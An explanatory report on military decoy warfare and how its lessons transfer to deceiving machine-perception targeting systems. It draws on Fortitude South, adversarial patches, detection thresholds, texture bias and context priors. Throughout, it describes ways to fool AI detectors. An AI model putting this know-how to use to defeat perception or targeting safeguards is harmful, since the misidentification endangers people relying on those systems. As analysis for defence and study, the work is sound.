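# What Decoy Warfare Teaches About Deceiving Machine Perception

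## What does a decoy do, and how does a machine recognise a target?

Decoy warfare is the branch of military deception that gives an enemy something false to find, such as an inflatable tank, a wooden aircraft or the radio traffic of an army that does not exist. For most of its history, the observer was a person, such as a pilot or an analyst studying a photograph. Software now does much of this work. Armies train it on labelled pictures to pick out vehicles and ships in camera or radar output, a task known as machine perception. Whether the old tricks still work depends on how they fooled people and how the software identifies a target.

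*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study supported by the CIA, defines deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. The deceiver tries to shape what the other side believes in order to influence what it does, and then to benefit from what it does. By that standard, a deception that the enemy believes has not succeeded until the deceiver benefits. A dummy tank that appears on an enemy map has achieved little until the enemy fires a missile at it or keeps a division waiting where no attack is coming.

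### Showing the false and hiding the real

A deceiver can show the observer something false or hide something true. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) calls the first simulation and the second dissimulation. An older field manual, the U.S. Army's *Deception Means*, sorts equipment in the same way. It also reserves the word "decoy" for things that draw attention away from somewhere more important, and calls a mere imitation a "dummy". The wider sense is more useful here, so in this report a decoy is any object or signal that the deceiver wants the observer to take for a real target. Concealment is any measure to stop the observer from detecting or recognising a real target. The two usually go together, since a column of false tanks does little good if the real ones are in plain view.

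Hiding tries to make an observer miss a target that is there, which is a false negative, while a decoy tries to make the observer report a target that is not there, which is a false positive. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues draw this distinction in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, but they tested only hiding. Their main conclusion, that such attacks threaten military systems less than the academic literature implies, therefore does not establish how much of a threat decoys pose.

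Enough false positives can also lead to false negatives. Zhang and colleagues point out that too many false positives tie up the people who check the reports, until the observer has to ignore the system. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Harvard policy report, gives a civilian example in which an attacker makes a security alarm go off at stray cats until the owner switches it off, and the attacker then walks in.

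### Unsure, or sure and wrong

Daniel and colleagues also sort deceptions by whether they leave the enemy unsure what to believe or certain of something false. The Allies' Plan Bodyguard of 1944 created uncertainty by threatening landings in Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, and it helped to keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. Germany created false certainty before it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The deception researcher Barton Whaley judged that its deception left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Germany had passed off its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and had played on Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come first.

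Pure cases of misleading deception are rare, because prudent commanders keep something in reserve for other possibilities. Daniel and colleagues estimate that Fortitude South, the 1944 plan that pointed the Germans to the Pas de Calais instead of Normandy, came perhaps three quarters of the way to being one. A misleading plan that falls short tends to produce only confusion, which may still be useful. The U.S. Army's current doctrine, *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), still makes the same distinction, between ambiguity-increasing and ambiguity-decreasing deception. It rates the latter as harder to plan because it requires thorough knowledge of the enemy's processes and intelligence systems.

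Image-recognition software gives each finding a score comparable to a human observer's doubt or certainty, although it does not assess where an invasion will land. In the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, the models attach a confidence score to each potential detection, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. A middling score roughly corresponds to an unsure observer, and a high score on a plywood tank to a misled one. But a general in doubt can wait for more information, and ambiguity-increasing deceptions exploit that delay. Software with a fixed cut-off immediately turns a doubtful score into a yes or a no, so the general learns of the doubt only if the designers pass the score along.

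### From the vehicle to the weapon

According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the U.S. Air Force divides the path to a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. We can follow a single tank at the edge of a wood through these steps.

Recognition begins with a sensor, which records the tank's signature, or how the target appears to that instrument. The signature is shape and colour to an ordinary camera, heat to a thermal camera, and a bright echo to a radar, since man-made objects tend to have smooth surfaces and right angles. Decoys, paint and netting all change the scene that the sensor records, and how good they need to be depends on who is looking and for how long. According to the older U.S. Army manual, a pilot in a low, fast attack has little time to judge a false tank, while interpreters of infrared photographs would probably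 reject it unless it gave off heat. In the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, simple visual decoys were enough to draw the fire of attacking aircraft.

The image then goes to a detector. A classifier labels an image, while a detector also locates the object in the image, usually by drawing a box around it. A detector can get the label wrong and the location right, or the reverse. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, one model often labelled a jeep as a building, even when nothing had been done to deceive it, but still drew the box in the right place.

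Video reaches the detector as a series of still frames, and a tracker joins the detections into a path, which makes hiding harder. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern on a moving vehicle defeated the detector in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough for a clever algorithm to build a track. This average slightly overstates the observer's chances. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a real pattern would probably work for long stretches and then fail for long stretches, and long gaps are harder to bridge. Repeated looks can also expose a decoy, since a tank that never moves from one photograph to the next looks suspicious.

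Sensor fusion combines the reports of several sensors into one judgement. The scenario of Zhang and colleagues has three sources: cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. Maven drew on 179 sources in its 2024 deployment with U.S. Central Command, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. If a decoy fools the camera but doesn't show up on radar, their reports conflict, and the fusion rule determines whether the system still takes the decoy for a real target.

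The remaining detections appear on a screen, where Maven marks each potential target with a yellow box. A person validates the label, compares the available means of attack by distance, fuel and time to strike, and gives the order. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers supposedly reviewed every target in that year's American campaign. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In the scenario of Zhang and colleagues, people check only positive detections, so a decoy must fool a person as well as the detector, while a tank that the detector missed gets no human review. After the strike, a decoy can benefit its owner again if the observer assessing the damage records the wreck as a destroyed tank.

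Deceivers could also break into the network and alter the images, or corrupt the data the model learns from. Zhang and colleagues sensibly set the break-in aside, because an intruder with that much access could do more harm than disguising a tank.

The vocabulary of Army doctrine predates this software but still covers it. In the U.S. Army manual of 2019, the enemy's reconnaissance is a conduit, meaning a path along which information travels, and a filter is any point on that path that condenses or biases the information. The target of the deception is the person with authority to decide. A detector is a filter in these terms, so deceiving it matters only if the error reaches the decision maker and changes a decision. Where software alone chooses what to strike, the filter is also the target.

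### Training, scores and thresholds

To train a detector, people first draw a box around each object in a large collection of images and name it. COCO, a standard public collection, holds 328,000 images with 2.5 million such labels in 91 classes, such as car, person, apple and clock. The model receives an image and outputs boxes, names and scores. A formula measures how far these are from the human labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the gap. Over many passes through the collection, the model learns patterns of shape, colour and texture that go with each name, and it can recognise a tank only by patterns learned this way.

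Developers often train a detector a second time on images closer to those it will process in use. The detector attacked in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) was trained first on COCO and then on more than 25,000 small overhead images of places with cars. Armies have their own image collections. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, that programme's training set contains four million or more labelled images of military objects.

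*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of training images matters. It tested detectors trained on civilian pictures on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The detectors were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and is higher when a detector finds more real objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one a human drew. The best model reached 29.3 per cent. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one model's score from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on views from the air, but lowered it from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on views from the ground. The low scores somewhat exaggerate the failure, because some boxes overlapped too little only because they left out the gun barrel.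 The civilian drone footage contained no tanks, so a model could not have learned from it to include the barrel.

Each box has a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, discards every box that scores below it, and reports the rest. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter as an example. An email that scores 0.51 counts as spam at a threshold of 0.5 but as ordinary mail at a threshold of 0.95.

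Here is a military version with invented numbers. A drone passes over ten objects. Five are real tanks, with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35. The others are a dummy tank (0.75), a combine harvester (0.60), a lorry (0.40), a shed (0.20) and a boulder (0.10).

| Threshold | Real tanks reported | Real tanks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

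No threshold classifies every object correctly, and deception makes the trade-off worse. To reject the dummy, the observer has to raise the threshold above 0.75, which also rejects three of the five real tanks. Concealment has the opposite effect: if netting cuts the second tank's score from 0.85 to 0.38, the observer can detect it only by lowering the threshold so far that the lorry is flagged too. False alarms can also far outnumber detections when tanks are rare. With ten tanks among 10,000 objects, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless object in a hundred raises about a hundred false alarms and finds at most ten tanks.

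### Two ways for a model to fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err, after studying the model or a substitute for it. The change to the input is often so slight that people still recognise the object, according to NIST (2025), the American standards institute. The change works because the patterns that a model learns from its data are brittle. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted adversarial example placed on or near an object.

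An input is out of distribution if it is unlike anything in the model's training data. Nobody has to design such an input, since unfamiliar weather or a new camera angle may be enough. The model still returns a label and a confidence score, and the score may be high.

The U.S. Air Force met this problem in 2021 without any enemy causing it. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that worked on a single missile seen at a slant, but failed on several missiles seen by a different sensor from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own confidence estimate was 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, in a remark also quoted by Air Force Times, and he blamed the training data.

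An inflatable tank may belong to neither category. If it is a good copy, the model labels it a tank, as its training prepared it to do.

### When does a lesson carry over?

A lesson from the history of decoys applies to machines if the weakness that the decoys exploited in human observers also exists in machines. This test requires identifying the weakness exactly, which is easy to get wrong. The Belfer Center report uses the inflatable tanks of Fortitude South as its model for attacks on AI. It argues that German reconnaissance looked for shapes and markings in photographs and that image-recognition software does much the same, so a painted inflatable can fool both. The comparison passes the test in this limited respect, because a German interpreter and a detector both judge an object by its appearance from a distance and cannot inspect it up close.

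But the balloons were only part of Fortitude South. Daniel and colleagues describe agents' reports, rumours and a bombing campaign that all supported the same story, and the U.S. Army adds that Hitler and his senior advisers already thought Calais the likeliest landing place. The plan therefore also exploited commanders' beliefs about the next landing, which are a different weakness from an interpreter's reliance on shapes. A detector that compares one frame with the patterns from its training has no such belief to exploit, but the officer who reads its output may well have one.

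## How did decoys deceive human analysts?

Fortitude South reinforced what German commanders already expected. It is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already holds than to change it, a rule deception planners call Magruder's principle, after the Confederate general John Magruder.

The principle helps an attacker whose best plan is obvious. Terrain, weather and supplies often favor one plan, and the enemy can usually work it out and prepare for it. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) describes two ways to achieve surprise anyway. The attacker can follow the obvious plan and try to persuade the enemy not to expect it, or do something less obvious and encourage the enemy to keep expecting the obvious plan. Drawing on experimental psychology, Heuer concluded that reinforcing the enemy's expectation is far easier than changing it.

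### Why people keep a mistaken belief

Intelligence analysts mostly work with ambiguous evidence, such as a poor photograph or a second-hand report. The more ambiguous the evidence, the more analysts' expectations shape what they see in it. First impressions also last. Heuer cites a 1964 experiment in which people who had first seen a blurred image still had trouble recognising it after it became clearer.

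New evidence then arrives in small pieces. No single report is strong enough to overturn the analyst's view, so the analyst fits each one into that view and rarely considers them all together. American analysts did this before the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, hastily comparing each day's report with the previous day's, according to an official review that Heuer describes. Once analysts have put a judgement in writing, they and their organisation also have an interest in it being right.

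People can explain away even blatant contradictions. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, hoping to make its other double agents look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing in him whatever he did. Psychologists later found similar persistence when they asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them random feedback on their accuracy. The participants kept their impressions of their own skill even after being told the feedback was meaningless. Heuer infers that a leak need not ruin a deception, since the enemy may keep the belief after learning that its source was false.

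People are also bad at noticing what is missing. When researchers gave experts an incomplete diagram of the ways a system could fail, the experts largely overlooked the gaps. An analyst counting tanks in a photograph might not ask why there are no fuel lorries. People also have more confidence in a few reports that agree than in a larger number that partly conflict, so deceivers try to control as many of the enemy's sources as they can.

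Suspicion does not necessarily help. An analyst who suspects a trick trusts all the evidence less and so relies more on existing beliefs. If the deceiver has built the trick on those beliefs, the evidence the analyst rejects as false will probably be true.

These biases work against a deceiver who has to change the enemy's mind. Heuer advises such a deceiver to begin with strong, obvious evidence and quickly follow it with more, because the enemy may ignore or forget weak hints that do not fit its existing beliefs. His account is plausible, but most of it rests on laboratory experiments. He acknowledges that it is hard to show that any one bias was the main cause of a particular historical mistake.

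### What the historical cases show

Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, tried to test such ideas on the historical record. He searched histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 for strategic surprises and deceptions that opened a war, a campaign or a major battle, and found 68 cases. He added the last one too late for some of his tables. Of the other 67, 49 involved both deception and surprise, 11 only surprise and 7 only deception. Surprise therefore accompanied 49 of the 56 attempts at deception, or about 88 per cent. Heuer, citing the same study, gives the success rate as 91 per cent and says 79 per cent of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions.

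These figures support Magruder's principle less than they seem to. If both of Heuer's percentages describe the same set of deceptions, then of every 100, 21 did not exploit a preconception and 9 failed. Even if all 9 failures were among those 21, the other 12 succeeded, a rate of 57 per cent. Changing an enemy's mind may be harder than confirming what the enemy already believes, but on these numbers it worked more often than not.

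The success rate is probably too high because of how Whaley found his cases. In the introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalls that only six came to his attention already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he adopted the rule of thumb of looking closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. This rule would not have led him to deceptions that the enemy ignored. To use invented numbers, if 50 of 100 deceptions work, and historians record 45 of the successes but only 6 of the failures, the recorded success rate will be 88 per cent.

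Some successes are probably missing too, since Whaley finished before Britain and the United States began to open their files on wartime deception. He could not tell, for instance, whether the British had deliberately encouraged German fears of a landing in the Balkans, as they had under Plan Bodyguard. But failed deceptions are easier to overlook than successful ones, so the missing cases probably still make deception look more successful than it was.

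In a U.S. Army deception manual republished by the Federation of American Scientists, 110 of 131 deceptions, or 84 per cent, matched what the enemy already believed. The manual presents this as confirmation that deceptions work better when they fit the enemy's beliefs, but the figure mainly shows that planners followed that principle, as the manual partly recognises. A proper test would include failures and compare how often deceptions succeeded with and against the enemy's beliefs. The manual adds that surprise was more likely when a deception matched those beliefs, but its record includes too few failures to settle the question.

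Whaley also compared casualties, after leaving out 16 extreme cases.

| Type of operation | Cases | Enemy casualties for each one on the attacking side |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

*Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) repeats these ratios and reports that American joint doctrine features Whaley's findings in its first chapter. The table suggests that deception helps mainly when it produces surprise, although the row for deception alone is based on only five cases. The table does not show that deception caused the whole difference between 2.0 and 6.3, because an army with the time and staff to prepare an elaborate deception may also have prepared a better attack.

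Whaley's most striking finding rests on only ten cases, in which detailed war plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five forged plans but dismissed four of the five genuine ones as forgeries. Heuer uses this to show that people also see deception where there is none. Another explanation, based on Magruder's principle, is that a forger writes what the enemy expects to read, while a commander seeking surprise chooses a plan the enemy will find unlikely.

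False alarms can create an expectation as well. They preceded 17 of the 102 operations in which Whaley found surprise, but only 3 of the 61 in which he found none. In at least 5 of the 17, the early warnings had been accurate, but the attacker had postponed. The sources who gave those warnings lost credibility just before they gave the correct date.

Experience in deceiving others gave little protection against being deceived. The British, the most methodical deceivers of the Second World War, kept expecting a German invasion, the danger they feared most, for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it. A German deception campaign that Whaley calls flimsy helped sustain this belief.

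### The army that was going to land at Calais

In Fortitude South, the Allies tried to convince the Germans that the First United States Army Group was assembling in south-east England to invade near Calais. Brent Douglas Dyck, writing for Warfare History Network, puts the group's strength at 11 imaginary divisions, or 150,000 men. Its commander was a real general, George Patton. According to English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard*, the Allies chose him because he was the senior American field commander and the one the Germans most feared.

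The Germans could learn about this army by listening to its radio traffic, reading reports from their spies in Britain, or sending aircraft to look. Fixed and mobile transmitters across the south-east produced a great volume of radio traffic. The spies were working for the British, and leaked details of the army group's units and positions a little at a time. The best known, Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, claimed to have a network of 27 agents, all of whom he had made up.

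The Allies set out dummy tanks, oil depots, airfields and landing craft to mislead aerial reconnaissance. Dyck counts 255 dummy landing craft at Folkestone, while Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft* describes scores of them further north, at Great Yarmouth and Lowestoft and on two Suffolk rivers. Crews hung washing on the craft, flew flags, sent up smoke and moved about in small boats. An analyst viewing the craft from above would have seen the same signs of daily life as on a real fleet.

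It is unclear how many German analysts ever saw the dummies. FAS's *Fortitude South* explains that the Luftwaffe could still fly some reconnaissance, so the deception had to hold up in photographs. According to the encyclopedia article *Operation Quicksilver (WWII)*, however, the Germans could not fly reconnaissance over England by then, and the planners did not rely mainly on dummy vehicles. FAS calls the dummies a great success but also reports that German pilots discovered and avoided virtually all the fake airfields. If so, some aircraft did get through, and their crews' best-documented response to a dummy was to recognise it as fake.

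The Calais story still survived. Whaley's research suggests why no analyst asked what false airfields were doing in that part of England. He found that intelligence staffs worked hard to expose dummies, but only to remove them from the map of real forces. He knew of no case in which they had mapped the dummies to find out what the enemy wanted them to believe. The larger deception therefore seldom failed when a dummy was exposed.

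German leaders believed the Allies would land at Calais. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded in the west, came to regard a landing anywhere else as a likely feint, according to Unseen Histories' *Double Crossing Hitler*. On 27 May 1944, ten days before the Normandy landings, Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that he expected the invasion at Calais and would not move troops from there even if a preliminary assault came in Normandy or Brittany. The Allies could follow such reactions through double agents and codebreaking.

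Historians disagree about how much of this was the Allies' doing. Maxmin (2016), in *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, lists Michael Howard and Ben Macintyre among those who consider the deception vital to the invasion and the double agents its main instrument. Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* (2009) that the Allies could have succeeded without it. By her account, the Germans expected a landing at Calais before Fortitude began, and their generals disagreed about where to place the reserves. Allied bombing had also damaged the French transport network so badly that the German 15th Army, stationed around Calais, probably could not have reached Normandy in time, whatever Hitler believed.

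Barbier's point about German expectations is consistent with Magruder's principle, which recommends reinforcing what the enemy already believes. But it makes the effect of the Allied deception hard to measure, because nobody can observe how long the Germans would have kept expecting a landing at Calais without it. The deception may have mattered most after 6 June, when the large landing in Normandy was strong evidence against Calais and the imaginary army still waiting in Kent gave the Germans a reason to discount that evidence. Barbier's argument about transport casts more doubt on the deception's importance, because if the 15th Army could not have moved in time, its commanders' beliefs hardly mattered.

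Maxmin sides with Howard and Macintyre, citing the share of German forces stationed around Calais and the light Allied losses on Utah Beach, fewer than 600 men. But the deployment could reflect what the Germans believed anyway, and the troops at Utah landed about 2,000 yards from their intended site, so their losses are poor evidence of what Fortitude achieved. HistoryNet's review of Barbier's book concludes that, at best, Garbo reinforced what the Germans already thought. That seems right about where the belief came from, though reinforcing it may still have helped the Allies a great deal.

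The dummies hardly figure in this argument. Historians who give Fortitude much of the credit chiefly credit the agents, and those who give it less point to bombing and German mistakes. The canvas fleet was there in case a German aircraft photographed the harbours. The picture would then match the agents' reports and the radio traffic, and people become more confident when sources agree. The fleet may not have been needed even for that, since Heuer's evidence suggests that analysts might not have noticed an empty harbour.

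### The landing that Iraq expected in 1991

The American-led coalition used the same method to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Fabian Villalobos and Scott Savitz of RAND describe the plan in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Intelligence indicated that Saddam Hussein expected a landing from the Persian Gulf and a drive north from Saudi Arabia into Kuwait. The coalition used decoys to signal that it planned to do this, and disguised the movement of its forces to the west. From there they circled behind the Iraqi army in Kuwait and cut it off. Iraqi resistance collapsed within four days of ground combat.

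As in 1944, the decoys supported what the enemy already believed and pointed to an attack that made military sense. This deception was easier, however, because the Iraqis had to be misled only until the coalition's western force was behind them, while Fortitude had to keep the 15th Army waiting for weeks after the real landing. Villalobos and Savitz credit the deception with bringing about the Iraqi collapse, which probably overstates its effect, since the coalition had also bombed Iraqi forces for weeks. They are more persuasive when they argue that deception is a kind of storytelling and that decoys are only a means of telling the story.

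### Dummies that needed no story

That description does not fit every decoy. The simple decoys that drew fire in 1973 were not part of a grand plan, and neither were many of the night decoy sites of the Second World War or the dummy tanks of Kosovo in 1999. Posey and Zesinger report that Ukraine confused Russian forces with rudimentary decoys in 2022. They class such tactics as ambiguity-increasing deception, which makes the enemy waste expensive munitions on cheap objects.

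Expectation still matters in these cases, but less. A pilot over a battlefield expects to find tanks there, so a dummy only has to look like one. The deceiver doesn't also have to mislead the pilot's superiors about a future offensive.

In 1967, American F-105 bombers flew predictable routes over North Vietnam, and North Vietnamese MiG-21 fighters had learned to intercept them. Colonel Robin Olds sent F-4 fighters instead. They copied the bombers' radio chatter and procedures and carried the same electronic jamming pods, which gave them a convincing F-105 signature. The MiGs attacked, and the Americans shot down seven of them without losing an aircraft. The North Vietnamese already expected bombers because of the F-105s' routine, so Olds did not need spies or an imaginary army to deceive them.

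A deception of this kind can also be brief. A dummy tank only has to fool a pilot until he drops a bomb on it, whereas Fortitude had to remain convincing to a whole general staff through weeks of new evidence.

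## Which cues deceive a machine, and does it have expectations?

Both a false signature and their own expectations misled the MiG pilots of 1967. Software that watches a battlefield may be vulnerable to false signatures yet have no expectations to mislead it. Two officers look for the machine's weakness in its pattern recognition. Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the U.S. Marine Corps, notes that an autonomous weapon feels no fear, so gunfire cannot make it take cover. He concludes that soldiers will have to learn to deceive its algorithms. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, sums up AI's near-term use in war as "find and fool", because AI is better than people at finding things in clutter but becomes unreliable at it when someone tries to mislead it.

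Ignoring stories and studying cues is a much better way to deceive some software than other software.

### Whatever predicts the label

A model being trained to recognize tanks can learn any pattern that helps it match the human labels, whether or not the pattern belongs to the tank.

Suppose an army trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs, half of which show a tank. It took most of the tank pictures on an exercise ground, so bare brown soil appears in 475 of the 500 tank pictures and in only 25 of the other 500. A model that responded only to the soil would be right about 950 of the 1,000 photographs. It would miss every tank in a green field and report a tank in every picture of ploughed land. Testing it on spare photographs from the same exercise ground would not reveal the fault, because the soil predicts the label there too.

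Real models combine many cues, most of them more relevant than soil, but a model can still depend heavily on a few features. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this brittleness in its discussion of Russia's striped army trucks. A classifier also normally assigns the same label to the same picture every time, while a human interpreter might reconsider or ask a colleague.

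### Texture and shape

The best-known experiment on learned cues set texture against shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software to repaint photographs of objects with the surface of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 pictures from 160 objects and 48 textures. They showed each picture to people for 0.3 seconds, asked them to choose one of 16 categories, and gave the same pictures to four image classifiers. Across this and eight other experiments, the project involved 97 people.

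When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, then a standard classifier, the figure was 22.1 per cent, and for the other three classifiers it was between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. Much of the classifiers' preference for texture came from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which meant texture no longer predicted the label, and its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent.

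Later work has made the result look less clear-cut. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed the original pictures to 88 people and found that many of the pictures were hard to make out. Agreement was 0.73 when viewers named the shapes and only 0.29 when they named the textures, where 1 means complete agreement. The shape score used for models is also a ratio, so a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The repainting also covered the background. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised the shape score of ordinary models about as much as retraining on repainted pictures did.

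Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict between cues by removing one cue at a time. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained.

| Observer | Texture smoothed away | Tiles shuffled |
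|---|---|---|
| People (20 participants) | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 95% | 76% |

The older network depended mainly on the shapes of parts, such as edges and corners, while CLIP's profile is almost the same as the human one. This experiment is better than the original, although smoothing probably leaves some texture behind. It suggests that the 2018 gap between people and machines came largely from the training methods of the time. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image models still mostly followed texture, and that adding language to their training moved them towards shape. That result rests partly on the kind of conflict pictures that Kim and colleagues criticise.

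Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on overhead images relied more on texture than networks trained on ordinary photographs or medical scans did. This is their most relevant finding for military purposes, but many of the classes were types of land, such as fields and housing, which have a characteristic texture. A detector trained to find vehicles from the air may well rely more on shape.

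The large commercial models of 2026 no longer misclassify the elephant-skinned cat, but they still take shortcuts. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on computer-generated scenes of simple blocks. One question was whether a cube would fit between two other objects. The cube covered 132 pixels and the gap only 60, but the cube was much nearer the camera and would have fitted easily. All three models said it would not fit.

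Dan arranged the scenes so that the obvious shortcut, such as comparing widths in the picture, gave the right answer exactly half the time. The models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the shortcut was right, or 7 to 29 points after he excluded two question types with doubtful items. On the medium-difficulty scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent when the shortcut was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. When given the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, the models answered 99 to 100 per cent correctly, so they could do the reasoning but misread the picture. Dan ran them at a low reasoning setting, and a higher one narrowed the gap on the fitting question for two of the models but didn't close it.

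In randomly arranged scenes, the shortcuts for four of the five relations were right 82 to 99 per cent of the time, so relying on them is reasonable until a deceiver arranges the scene to make them fail. People take a similar shortcut. When Dan had the models draw the scenes from above, Opus 5.5 corrected for distance about as well as people do when they look at real scenes.

### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

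Wildlife cameras provide a natural test of how much a model depends on background, because each camera photographs the same view for months. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. The region and the species were the same, but the error rate rose from 19 per cent at the familiar sites to 41 per cent at the new ones.

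Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error to 8 per cent at familiar sites and 20 per cent at new ones. The background had therefore caused much of the error, but with most of it removed the error was still more than twice as high at new sites, so lighting, camera type and viewing angle probably mattered too. In a simpler example from Beery and colleagues, a commercial labelling service gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for cows in an Alpine pasture but left it out of its top five labels for cows on a beach.

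Others have found the same pattern since. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of 47,279 pictures from Canadian parks, in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6 per cent at the training sites to 68.7 per cent elsewhere. That study also used an older type of network. Newer models do worse on wildlife-camera pictures too, though perhaps for a different reason. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) found that four small general-purpose models and one specialist scored between 9.6 and 26.6 points lower on wildlife-camera pictures than on clear photographs. It attributes the drop to the pictures' generally poor legibility, as they are often dark or blurred, and does not compare familiar sites with new ones.

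Not every failure on an odd background is caused by the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that two versions of CLIP did about 10 and 6 points worse on animals in unusual settings, and that isolating the animal from its surroundings hardly changed the gap. Those pictures may have been harder for other reasons.

### Expectation without a theory of the enemy

Magruder's principle does not seem to apply to a detector that processes one frame at a time, because such a detector has no beliefs about the enemy's plans. It retains nothing from earlier frames and receives no agents' reports or rumours.

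The other side of the argument starts from what the score means. A well-trained classifier estimates how likely a label is given the picture, and that estimate depends on how common the object was in the training data, in surroundings like these. In the language of probability, the training data supply a prior:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

A blurred shape might be four times as common among tanks as among other objects. If the training pictures of woodland tracks contained as many tanks as other objects, the odds that the shape is a tank are 4 to 1, and the model should estimate an 80 per cent chance. If the pictures of farmyards contained one tank for every 19 other objects, the odds are 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. With the threshold at 0.5, the model would classify the same shape as a tank on a woodland track but not in a farmyard.

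Large models do show this kind of effect. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four of them whether a photograph contained certain objects, some that suited the scene, such as a bat on a baseball field, and some that did not. On F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms, GPT-5 scored 100 for the expected objects and 61 for the unexpected ones. The other three models fell from at least 96 to about 58. In a photograph of an office, GPT-5 found the computer mouse but missed a prominent train. In a photograph of a baseball field, it reported a ball that was not there.

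Li and colleagues' claim that the drop must come from the context is too strong. The photographs were the same in both rounds, but the objects were different, and some may have been harder to see. The comparison also used only 50 questions of each kind. On the full test of 2,000 questions about unexpected or misleadingly plausible objects, GPT-5 scored 78.6, and two detectors that search for any named object scored about 72. Still, the false alarms fit the context explanation well. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) likewise suspect that models report objects because they often appeared together in training.

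Models that learn from text also get expectations from it. They learn from many sentences that dogs have four legs, for example, and researchers test the effect with pictures of dogs that have five. According to *CounterCount* (2026), several studies have found that such knowledge can override what the picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes one such test, with 273 images of birds and mammals, each with an extra leg.

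A detector does have expectations about what things look like and where they are usually found. A deceiver can exploit them, because a false tank needs less evidence in a likely place than in an unlikely one. But the deceiver cannot build them up, as the Allies did when they spent months giving the Germans evidence of an imaginary army. A detector's expectations stay the same until its owner retrains it.

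### Beliefs that last from frame to frame

Trackers and fusion software do update their estimates as evidence comes in. A tracker predicts where a vehicle will be in the next frame and may discard a detection that is too far from the prediction. Other software keeps a running probability that an object is a tank and updates it much as in the formula above, using the result of each look as the starting odds for the next.

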